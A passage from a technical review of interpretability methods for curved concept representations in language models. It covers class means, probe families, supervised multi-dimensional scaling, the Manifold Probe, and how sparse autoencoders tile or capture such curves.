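*Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), which draws on neuroscience, calls an ordinary probe a decoder and contrasts it with an encoder, which predicts the activation from the variable. A decoder ignores any variation in the activations unrelated to the variable, whereas an encoder measures how much of the activations' total variation the variable explains. Finding where the activations lie requires something like an encoder. The simplest one predicts the class mean, which is the average activation for each value of the variable.

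Gurnee and colleagues built a dataset by removing all newlines from varied prose and inserting new ones at word boundaries, so that no line was longer than k characters, with k ranging from 15 to 150 in steps of 5. They ran Haiku on these texts and averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 class means. PCA on these means gives the six components mentioned earlier, which capture 95% of the variance. The means form something like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

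Averaging recovers the curve if the additive model from the first section holds and everything else the network represents has the same average at every count. The mean for count z is then the point on the curve for z plus that average. The average shifts all the means equally, and PCA removes the shift when it centres the data, so the means trace the curve apart from sampling noise. The calculation doesn't use the order of the counts or assume a shape, so the smooth result is informative. The number of components is also informative, because 150 means could have filled 149 dimensions. With only seven weekdays, six components would capture all the variance among the means however they were arranged.

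However, the 95% refers to the means. Researchers often fit a smooth curve through the means with splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces, but individual activations can lie far from the curve even when it fits the means well.

Another weakness is that other variables may also change, on average, with the count. In this dataset, a count of 120 can occur only in lines allowed to be at least 120 characters wide, so the average line width rises with the count. Because Haiku also represents line width, the class means mix some of it into the curve for the count. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the model may also use the subspace found by PCA for unrelated features. They consider this less of a problem here because the count is present at nearly every token, which leaves little opportunity for other features to share the subspace.

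### One probe for each value

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with 150 classes, one for each count. It computes a score wⱼᵀx + bⱼ for each count j, where wⱼ is a weight vector, and converts the 150 scores into probabilities. The training penalises confusing 42 with 43 as much as confusing 42 with 142, so any order among the weight vectors has to come from the activations.

The weight vectors turned out to be ordered, and six components capture 82% of their variance. The classifier is typically off by five characters, the same figure as in the capacity argument. The probes' average scores show the same ringing and dilation as the curve.

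The 150 weight vectors need not have exactly the same shape as the 150 means. A class mean is the average of the activations for one count, while a weight vector is the direction that best separates those activations from the activations for other counts. If an unrelated concept varies strongly along one direction, a good probe will give that direction little weight, even if the means differ along it, because using it would add noise. For Gaussian noise with the same covariance around every mean, the ideal weight vectors are the means multiplied by the inverse of that covariance. This may partly explain why six components capture less of the variance for the probes than for the means.

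In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned the idea of a probe family into a general method called linear field probing, which they had first presented at a workshop in 2025. A feature field is a feature whose value is a function, such as the probability that a model assigns to each possible position of an object. The method assigns a vector Ψ(z) to every point z in the function's domain, and the inner product of the activation x with Ψ(z) gives the function's value at z. Yocum and colleagues prove that the geometry of the vectors Ψ(z) determines which functions the activations can represent linearly. For instance, if the vectors for the weekdays lie on a flat circle, every such function is a constant plus a single wave around the week, so no activation could represent a function that is high on Monday and Wednesday but low on Tuesday.

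Classifiers for arbitrary categories would also produce a set of vectors, so we need evidence that these vectors belong to one continuous field. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues checked this in Llama 3.2 1B in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). Their prompts were long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely match that distribution, so its activations must contain information about the mean. Sarfati and colleagues trained one classifier to distinguish nine values of the mean, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100.

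The classifier's accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. The similarity between its weight vectors changed smoothly with the distance between the means. Interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400 gave an approximation of the vector for 350, whereas such interpolation would make no sense for categories such as cats, dogs and horses. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked worse and worse on pairs farther along the range, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature. That follows only if the threshold is reset for each pair, because even on a straight line a fixed threshold between 300 and 350 would put 400 and 450 on the same side.

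Sarfati and colleagues stress that probes can form a simple family even when the activations are arranged in a complicated way. Their example is a set of points on a helicoid, a surface like a spiral ramp. If a point's class depends only on its position along one axis, all the probe vectors point along that axis, although the activations span three dimensions. If the class boundaries turn as the variable changes, the probe vectors have to turn with them and need at least two dimensions. So when the probe vectors lie on a line, a straight readout is enough, but the activations may still bend.

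### Comparing hypotheses about the shape

Neither class means nor probe families come with a test of whether the result is a circle, an open arc or a set of clusters. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, proposed one. A researcher states each hypothesis as a rule for the distance d between any two labels. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations in which the distances come out as the rule predicts, by minimising

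Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)² )², summed over all pairs of inputs i and j.

Here xᵢ is the activation for input i and yᵢ is its label. Minimising this sum directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues use an approximation in three steps:

1. They compute the squared distances d² between all labels and put them in a matrix D.
2. Classical multi-dimensional scaling converts these distances into positions. It centres the rows and columns of D, multiplies by −½, and takes the m leading eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. For a circular rule, the result is a circle with one point per label.
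3. A ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, maps the activations to these positions.

They use three dimensions (m = 3) for every hypothesis. To score a hypothesis, they apply W to activations that they held out from the fit and compute the stress

S = Σ ( ‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ )² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

A stress of zero means a perfect match, and a projection that collapses all points into one has a stress of 1. The reported score is −log S, so higher is better. The following scores are for calendar dates in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B's instruction-tuned sibling, where labels run from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December and δ is the difference between two labels:

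| Shape | Distance rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 1.45 |
| Half circle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.71 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 1.86 |
| Separate clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | 0.49 |

The circle fits best, but the half circle fits almost as well, even though it puts 31 December as far as possible from 1 January. Across tasks, the best shape often did not fit significantly better than the next two or three under ordinary cross-validation. Tiblias and colleagues then refitted everything on 500 random resamples, and the best shape then fit significantly better in all tasks but one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the resamples all reuse the same prompts, and with enough resamples even a tiny advantage becomes significant.

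The near-ties may occur because the score ignores the directions that W leaves out. When the hypothesis is a line, the target positions are just the labels, and the method reduces to an ordinary linear probe. When it is a circle, the method reduces to a probe for the sine and cosine of the label. The rippled five-dimensional curve from the previous section would score as a perfect circle because its coordinates include an exact circle. A curve that bends through many dimensions has many projections, and several of them may fit different hypotheses quite well. Tiblias and colleagues suggest instead that models may build several valid representations of the same variable.

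Tiblias and colleagues mainly applied their method to questions about time. Each prompt contains a description of three people who did the same thing at different times, followed by a question such as who did it first. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and several base models. Dates usually fitted a circle best. Durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and events of the twentieth century mostly fitted a half circle. As they acknowledge, the logarithmic result is doubtful because the durations in their prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically. In a separate test on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder.

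The best-fitting shape also depended on the question, even when the sentences before it were of the same kind. Activations at the prompt's last token fitted a circle of dates when the prompt asked who had acted first, but separate clusters for the seasons when it asked who had acted in spring. A search at one token position can therefore miss a shape that exists at another. For clock times, Tiblias and colleagues found a clear circle at the token that states the time but no orderly shape at the end of the prompt.

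They ran two kinds of checks. Shuffling the labels cut the score for the circle of dates in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B from about 1.9 to 1.0. Adding noise to the activations within the subspace that the method had found reduced accuracy, even when this subspace had only two dimensions, whereas adding noise to random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The noise test shows that the model needs information from the subspace, but not that the information has to form a circle, because noise would destroy it in any arrangement. Most of the models had orderly shapes and still answered no better than chance, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

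When a question had only two possible labels, warm or cold months, almost every hypothesis received exactly the same score, because two clusters have only one distance between them. The method also can only rank the shapes a researcher lists and cannot propose new ones.

### Learning the functions as well as the directions

All the probes described so far have fixed targets. An ordinary linear probe predicts the variable z itself, and a circular probe predicts its sine and cosine. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) made an early attempt to learn the target. Their "Taylor probe" fits a polynomial a₁z + a₂z² + … + aₙzⁿ together with a linear readout of the activations that predicts it. The fit uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard method for finding the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. They applied the probe to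 25 very small transformers trained to continue sequences of the form y = wx. These networks represented the slope w linearly, quadratically or not at all, and polynomials of higher degree added little.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, extended this idea to arbitrary smooth functions and to full-sized language models. The resulting method, the Manifold Probe, starts from the additive model x = φ(z) + η. Here φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z, and η is the contribution of everything else. The method assumes that η is statistically independent of z. Any curve in a d-dimensional subspace can be written as

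φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where each f is an ordinary function of the variable and each u is a direction in activation space. For the weekday circle, the two functions are a cosine and a sine, and the directions are the perpendicular axes of the plane.

The probe learns the functions first. It looks for a function f and a linear readout wᵀx + b that agree as closely as possible, by minimising the average of

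(f(z) − wᵀx − b)².

The function f must have mean zero and variance one, because otherwise setting everything to zero would give a perfect match. After finding the best function, the probe finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

This recovers the curve because, with unlimited data, the procedure can only return combinations of the curve's functions f₁ to f_d, up to an added constant. For any fixed readout w, the function of z that best matches it is the average readout at each z. Since η is independent of z, this average is wᵀφ(z) plus a constant, and wᵀφ(z) is a combination of f₁ to f_d.

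A second regression then finds a direction for each function f, the vector u for which u·f(z) is closest to the activations. These vectors generally differ from the readout vectors w, for the same reason that class means differ from probe weights. The method uses u to place points on the estimated curve.

With a finite sample, a sufficiently flexible f could follow the noise. Modell builds f from splines, f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + … + β_m h_m(z), and adds two penalties to the sum of squared errors:

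Σ (f(zᵢ) − wᵀxᵢ − b)² + λ_w ‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The first penalty discourages large readout weights. The second discourages bending of f as a function of z, because f″ is zero for a straight line and large for a function that wiggles. Several gently bending functions can still together trace a strongly bent curve in activation space.

This problem has an exact solution. Let X contain the centred activations, one per row, and let H contain the centred values of the spline functions. For any given β, the best w is the solution of a ridge regression, whose fitted values are AHβ with A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ. Substituting this solution removes w from the problem. What remains is to minimise βᵀMβ, where

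M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f R,

and R is the matrix for which βᵀRβ equals the integral of f″². The variance condition is βᵀΣβ = 1, with Σ = HᵀH/n for n examples. The solutions satisfy the generalised eigenvalue equation

Mβ = νΣβ,

and the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues ν give the functions that the activations predict best. In practice, Modell alternates between fitting w with f fixed and fitting f with w fixed, because this makes it easier to choose the strength of the penalties from the data. The alternation converges to the same solution under mild conditions.

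The Manifold Probe ranks its functions by how reliably a linear readout recovers them, whereas PCA on class means ranks coordinates by how far they spread the means apart. The probe can therefore give a high rank to a coordinate with little variance if the coordinate stands out clearly from the noise.

### Release dates and places in Llama 2 7B

Modell tested the probe on two datasets that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used to show that language models represent time and space linearly. One contains 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other 17,381 places in the mainland United States. For each item, Modell gave Llama 2 7B only a short name, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and recorded the activation at the name's last token. Modell then trained the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

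For release dates, the most predictable function was almost exactly the year itself, which agrees with the earlier linear result. But the activations also predicted other functions of the year, which a probe for the year alone could not have found. At layer 16, Modell rotated the first five functions so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions approximately separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Their R² on the test data ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, so the readout leaves more than half of each function's variance unexplained, and the activations are widely scattered around the estimated curve.

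For places, the best function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. Three functions clearly stood out, which suggests a bent sheet rather than a flat map. After a similar rotation of the first 32 functions, many were concentrated on individual states.

Modell then used the curve for steering, prompting the model for the release year of each of 1,400 works from the test set, 200 from each decade. Using a curve in three dimensions and a target year z, Modell added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, at one layer at a time. Modell measured success by the probability that the model's answer was within two years of the target.

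The intervention partly succeeded in moving the answers toward the target. It worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade the work came out. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, perhaps because the date information had by then moved to other token positions. Success also depended heavily on the target year. The model still answered with a year almost every time, except when the target was in the 1950s.

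The steering result is good evidence that the estimated directions carry information the model uses when it states a date. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve's shape, because Modell compared steered runs only with unsteered ones. A fair test of the shape would also compare them with steering along a straight line through the same subspace. The method also adds a large multiple of a point on the curve without removing the original date, so the resulting activation may be far from the curve.

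### Correlated variables and small samples

The Manifold Probe and class means both rely on the same independence assumption, which real data often violate. Suppose a model represented whether a work is a song or a book, but not its release date. If the share of songs in the dataset rose steadily over the decades, the class means would drift steadily from "book" toward "song", and the Manifold Probe would find a smooth function of the year that can be predicted from the activations. Steering wouldn't fully rule out this explanation, because changing the genre or style can also change the year the model predicts.

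Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal this error either. It breaks the link between the labels and everything in the activations, including the correlated variable, so the false curve disappears along with any true one. It is better to construct the data so that other properties have the same distribution at every value of the variable. Tiblias and colleagues came close to this by combining names, actions and times at random, though this made the prompts rather artificial. For the character count, one could compare only lines of the same width.

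Independence between the variables is not enough if their contributions to the activations are not additive. Sarfati and colleagues tested additivity using the mean and standard deviation of normal distributions. They fitted one curve through the average activations for different means and another through those for different standard deviations, then added the two displacements to predict the activations for other combinations. The predictions clearly missed the actual positions. The position on one curve can therefore depend on the other variable, and a method that averages over that variable returns a blend of several curves.

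Activations have thousands of dimensions, and when there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear map can generally send the training activations to any positions, including a perfect circle. Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 activations for each search, so their results depend entirely on the penalty in the regression and on the held-out data. Modell estimates that the Manifold Probe may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models. With fewer examples, one can first reduce the activations to their leading principal components, but this may discard the concept if it accounts for little of the variance.

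The researcher still has to choose the variable, although some methods are less sensitive to the choice than others. Replacing each year with its logarithm changes the target of a linear probe and the distances in supervised multi-dimensional scaling. It does not change the class means, and it matters little to the Manifold Probe, which can learn a logarithm if the activations predict one. This flexibility does not help if the model represents a different quantity. Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They identified the right variables only after looking at the model's sparse features.

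## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a curve?

Gurnee and colleagues found the right variables using sparse features from a crosscoder, a variant of an SAE whose features span several layers. The crosscoder was trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku and has 10 million features. Ten of them together represent the character count, each responding to a different range of counts.

### Ten features for one count

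The first two features turned up on the last word of the "aluminum" prompt. One seemed to fire at character counts between 35 and 55, the other between 45 and 65. To find more, Gurnee and colleagues computed each feature's tuning curve, which is its average strength at every character count, and kept the features whose curves were smooth and varied strongly. Neighbouring tuning curves overlap, so two features are active for most character counts. The tuning curves also widen as the count increases, which matches the gradual loss of resolution along Haiku's curve.

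They then rebuilt the residual stream from these ten features alone and averaged the result for each count. The rebuilt path stays close to the 150 class means, with slight kinks near the directions of the ten features. Two or three features are active at any count, and their relative strengths are enough to determine where the count lies between them. This comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show how well the ten features rebuild an individual activation.

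Researchers call it tiling when many features cover a manifold and each is active on one stretch of it. The term comes from neuroscience. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, and together the cells cover the whole space.

An older example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described ten neurons in one of its layers that respond to curved edges, whatever their brightness, texture or colour. Each neuron fires most strongly at one orientation and less as the edge turns away from it. Together the neurons span the full range of orientations, but with gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained an SAE on the same layer. Some of its features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

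In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary whose directions come in blocks that switch on and off together. A single block stayed active for curved edges of every orientation. Waves with one, two and three cycles per full turn made up 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance, so the block holds a rippled loop. Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of SAE features for orientation is an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. That is plausible for the SAE features but harder to accept for the neurons, which also tile the orientations. InceptionV1 applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, so the neurons are real parts of its computation.

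### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE that rebuilds activations accurately must preserve any curve they lie on, but it can divide the curve among its features in different ways. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases. In capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold and rebuilds every point on it. In shattering, each feature covers one stretch, with little overlap between stretches. In dilution, many features overlap redundantly, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling.

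A sparse autoencoder could represent the flat weekday circle from the first section in any of these ways. Four features pointing along u, −u, v and −v would capture it, with Tuesday as 0.62 u + 0.78 v. Seven features, one for each day, would shatter it. A diluted version might have features for Tuesday, for the start of the week and for working days, with several of them active on any given day.

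Formally, an SAE captures a manifold at precision ε if a group S of at most k features satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold, summed over the features i in S.

Here k is the embedding dimension, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ(x) is its strength. A flat circle has k = 2, but two directions with non-negative strengths can reach less than half of a circle around the origin. The four-feature solution above therefore fails the definition, although it is compact in the ordinary sense.

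Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows from three conditions:

1. The dictionary contains k directions that span exactly the flat subspace around the manifold.
2. The cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. The limit is 1/3 for a flat circle and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions.
3. The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ.

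The manifold can then be rebuilt from those k directions with an error proportional to λ. The theorem shows that the strengths will concentrate on a suitable group of directions if the dictionary contains one, but the first condition assumes that training has produced such a group. The second condition fails once an SAE has tiled a curve finely, since the directions for Monday and Tuesday, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.62. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks features one at a time and allows negative strengths.

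Training may well lead elsewhere, because the sparsity penalty can reward tiling. Suppose n evenly spaced directions surround a circle of radius 1, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. The two strengths then add up, on average, to

tan(π/n) / (π/n),

which is 1.27 for four features, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. The error is zero in all three cases, but a penalty on total strength falls by up to 21% as features are added. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw this pattern when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as the features tiled the circle more finely, and it levelled off only after dozens of features.

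### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their account on artificial data with known manifolds. They took eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) in six variants each, and placed these 48 manifolds at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of four points, each from a different manifold. They trained SAEs with 512 features on these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 active features per input.

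Capture here is the share of a manifold's variance that can be rebuilt from the strengths of the few features whose directions best explain it, ignoring all other features. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few features were allowed to be active and diluted them when many were. Capture was best at about four active features, but even there it can't have been complete, because most of the shapes need two to four dimensions and each input combined four shapes. The features' joint firing separated the manifolds most cleanly at 8 to 16 active features, so the best number depends on the measure.

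In the second test, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They applied the same measure to curves and surfaces for concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. The rebuilt variance kept rising well after the number of selected features passed the embedding dimension, where capture would have made it level off. They interpret this as dilution. Non-negative strengths can double the number of features needed, which could explain a small excess, but they report that diluted groups are often ten times larger than the embedding dimension. The result is an average over concepts and SAE types at one layer of one model, so some concepts or SAE types may be exceptions.

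The tuning curves fit this reading. In the space around the weekday circle, the most active feature differs from one weekday to the next. When the inputs are years, most of the SAEs have some features that carry information about the decade and others that fire on years ending in a particular digit. The last-digit features may partly reflect how the model splits text, since Llama 3 models break a year such as 1987 into "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token. A feature for the token "7" would fire on every year ending in 7 even if the model had no curve of years.

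### Reading and steering one feature at a time

Feature labels can obscure a temperature scale, as they did the rhyme curve in the first section. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat at the other. Finding the whole group of features without already knowing the variable is a separate problem.

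Steering with a single feature also goes wrong in a predictable way. In the version of the weekday circle with one feature for each day, a researcher might try to change Monday to Wednesday by adding the Wednesday feature at full strength. The sum of the two vectors points exactly at Tuesday and is 25% too long. Even at double strength, the result is closer in angle to Tuesday than to Wednesday. To reach Wednesday, the researcher would also have to remove the Monday feature. With diluted features, the researcher would have to change many strengths at once. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with individual SAE features has often been ineffective or brittle, but their steering experiments moved between class means and did not compare single features with groups of features.

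They offer a similar explanation for why SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. On a loop of calendar dates, a set of evenly spaced features works equally well after any rotation, so two training runs can produce different dictionaries that are equally good. They tested a version of this idea by comparing SAEs of different types. The features' directions matched poorly, as did their strengths on random text. On inputs from a single manifold, the strengths matched well, so the SAEs had captured the same shape even though they divided it differently. Some of this match was expected, because any SAE that reconstructs the manifold accurately has to preserve its shape.

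Tiling doesn't always make features unstable. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count features in dictionaries of several sizes, although some split further by line width. One reason may be that features on a curve with two ends can't all slide round together, as they could on a loop.

### Could curves use up a growing dictionary?

If finer tiling keeps lowering the loss, a larger SAE might use its extra features on common curves instead of rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They assume that the ith most common concept occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n SAE features falls as n^−β. A large α means that a few concepts dominate, and a small β means that the loss keeps falling slowly as features are added.

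The best way to divide N features among the concepts is to make the gain from one more feature the same for every concept. The number of features for concept i is then proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). If β is larger than α, the number of concepts that receive at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE with ten times as many features would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, and all others were simply present or absent. Even so, when β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

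Whether real SAEs are in this regime depends on α and β, and nobody knows either value. SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, which would be low enough to cause concern. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues looked at Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Feature firing rates fell with rank to the power of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another, which they took to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the power as −(1+α), so the measured powers would make α negative and the problem would not arise. They also warn that the firing rates of SAE features may not reflect how often the underlying concepts occur.

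They consider the best argument against the problem to be that the SAEs stopped tiling when the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in direction. The loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, one for each sign, which is close to capture. This is probably because the encoder uses a fixed threshold, so a feature can't cover the same narrow stretch at every radius. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. The weekday cone from the first section also varies in radius. But both SAE types in this experiment used thresholds, and an SAE that keeps the k strongest features would not have the same limitation.

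They also checked Gemma Scope, reasoning that very fine tiling would leave many features with nearly identical directions. In some of the SAEs, only 10 to 100 features had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but the check would miss moderate tiling. A flat circle needs about 26 evenly spaced features before neighbours become that similar, and the check would also miss ten features tiling a character count. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues later found in Llama is also moderate, so it doesn't settle whether curves take up a large share of a dictionary.

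### Curvature and reconstruction error

Curvature may also limit how accurately an SAE of any practical size can reconstruct activations. Near a given point, a few active features approximate a manifold by a flat patch. At a distance s from that point, a curve with curvature κ deviates from the patch by roughly κs²/2. Halving the width of the patches cuts this error to a quarter, but it takes twice as many patches to cover a curve and about a thousand times as many to cover a ten-dimensional manifold.

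In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and compared this rate with the geometry of the layer's activations. In the 9B model, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the rate between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. The geometric measures also predicted the rates for blocks of layers left out of the fit better than any function of depth did, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise merely because curvature and dimension change with depth.

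Intrinsic dimension and curvature are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in the rate of improvement, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained more of the variation in the error that remained in the largest SAE (51%, compared with 23% for dimension). The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

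These results concern the high-dimensional cloud of all activations at a layer rather than the curve for one concept. Curvature alone need not cause error, since four features can reconstruct a flat circle exactly. An SAE has difficulty when a manifold bends through more dimensions than there are active features. For most Gemma layers, the estimated rate is based on only two dictionary sizes. Zaher and colleagues do not claim that the remaining error would persist in an infinitely large SAE.

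### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues see features and curves as two descriptions of the same object, so they don't regard tiling as a failure. The strengths of ten features and a position on a curve both describe Haiku's estimate of the character count, and they contain the same information apart from reconstruction error. Computations can likewise be described as interactions between features or as movements of a curve.

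The feature description is true, but it makes the computation look more complicated than it is. To describe how an attention head compares the character count with the line width, it needs a weight for every pair of a character-count feature and a line-width feature. With ten features for each quantity, that makes 100 weights, whereas the geometric description needs a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax".

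Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation in DINOv3, a recent vision model, to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size they tried. Much of the difference comes from specifying which blocks or directions are active. Choosing 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks takes 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 single directions takes 239. This supports the idea that single directions are a wasteful description, though a shorter description may not match how the network computes.

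The geometric description has drawbacks too, because researchers have to know the variable and construct data for it. This takes a lot of their time and may not work for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. Gurnee and colleagues used only features for the parts of the line-breaking task that depend on the meaning of the text. Even for the character count, the features were hard to interpret. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to newlines, and reading the passages that activated them did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text with controlled line widths.

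## How are curves found when the variable is unknown?

A researcher can probe only for variables they have already thought of. Finding other variables requires a method that starts from activations on ordinary text or images and returns candidate shapes. Some methods search a trained SAE for groups of features that together cover one manifold. Others replace the SAE with a decomposition whose units each have several dimensions from the start.

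### Grouping features by direction

Engels and colleagues reasoned that tiling itself should give a circle away. Since the sparsity penalty favours many directions spread around the circle, each one close to the next, clustering the directions by cosine similarity should bring them together. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between all pairs of SAE directions and cluster the directions.
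2. Run the SAE on many activations and rebuild each one from the features in a single cluster, with all other features set to zero. Skip activations on which no feature in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors, then inspect the plots or score them automatically.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which groups features using the eigenvectors of their similarity matrix. Inspecting about 500 of the clusters by hand revealed circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century.

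Their Mistral 7B SAE had 65,536 features, too many for spectral clustering to be practical, so they linked each feature's direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. At layer 8, this gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 and found only the circles for the days of the week and the months. Both circles included points that a search by known values would have missed. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

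The linking rule needs an SAE whose features are spaced fairly closely around the circle. For the weekday circle from the first section, one feature per day gives neighbours a cosine similarity of 0.62, and the links form a complete ring. With five evenly spaced features, the similarity drops to 0.31, which is too low to link them. The rule also fails on the compact solution with features along u, −u, v and −v, because their similarities are all 0 or −1.

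Engels and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where it recovered two circles almost exactly. This was easier than finding curves in real activations, in which many concepts overlap, because each data point lay on only one of the circles.

Engels and colleagues also ranked the GPT-2 clusters by two scores for whether a cluster's points could be split into simpler features. The weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th, so someone who read only the top 30 would have found all three. The ranking depends somewhat on how one combines the scores, and another reasonable combination put the months 105th. The researchers had already found the circles by eye, so the ranking only confirmed them.

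### Grouping features by when they fire

Bhalla and colleagues propose finding manifolds by looking at which features fire together and which rarely do. They argue that the directions of features are the wrong evidence, because features that capture a manifold compactly can be at right angles to each other, and features that cover different stretches of it can point in quite different directions.

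Raw counts of joint firing are misleading, because a feature that is almost always active will fire together with everything. Two features may also fire together only because both go along with a third. To separate these effects, Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active on an input and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active features a probability

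p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The field hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct relation between features i and j, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent given all the other features.

For just two features, the coupling is

J = ¼ log( p₊₊ p₋₋ / (p₊₋ p₋₊) ),

where p₊₊ is the share of inputs on which both are active, p₊₋ the share on which only the first is active, and so on. Suppose each feature is active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, they fire together on 1% of inputs, and J is 0. If they fire together on 5%, J is 0.71. If they do so on only 0.1%, J is −0.63.

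A positive coupling means that one feature makes the other more likely to fire, and a negative coupling makes it less likely. When a small group of features captures a manifold, they all fire together, so their couplings are mostly positive. When the features shatter the manifold, each one excludes the others, so the couplings are mostly negative. Dilution gives a mixture, because features on the same stretch of the manifold fire together while those on distant stretches exclude each other.

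The full procedure is as follows:

1. Record which features are active on each input.
2. Fit the fields and couplings. An exact fit would require a sum over every possible pattern of active features, so Bhalla and colleagues maximise a "pseudo-likelihood" instead, which measures how well the model predicts each feature from all the others. A penalty sets weak couplings to zero, and a standard statistical criterion (EBIC) determines its strength.
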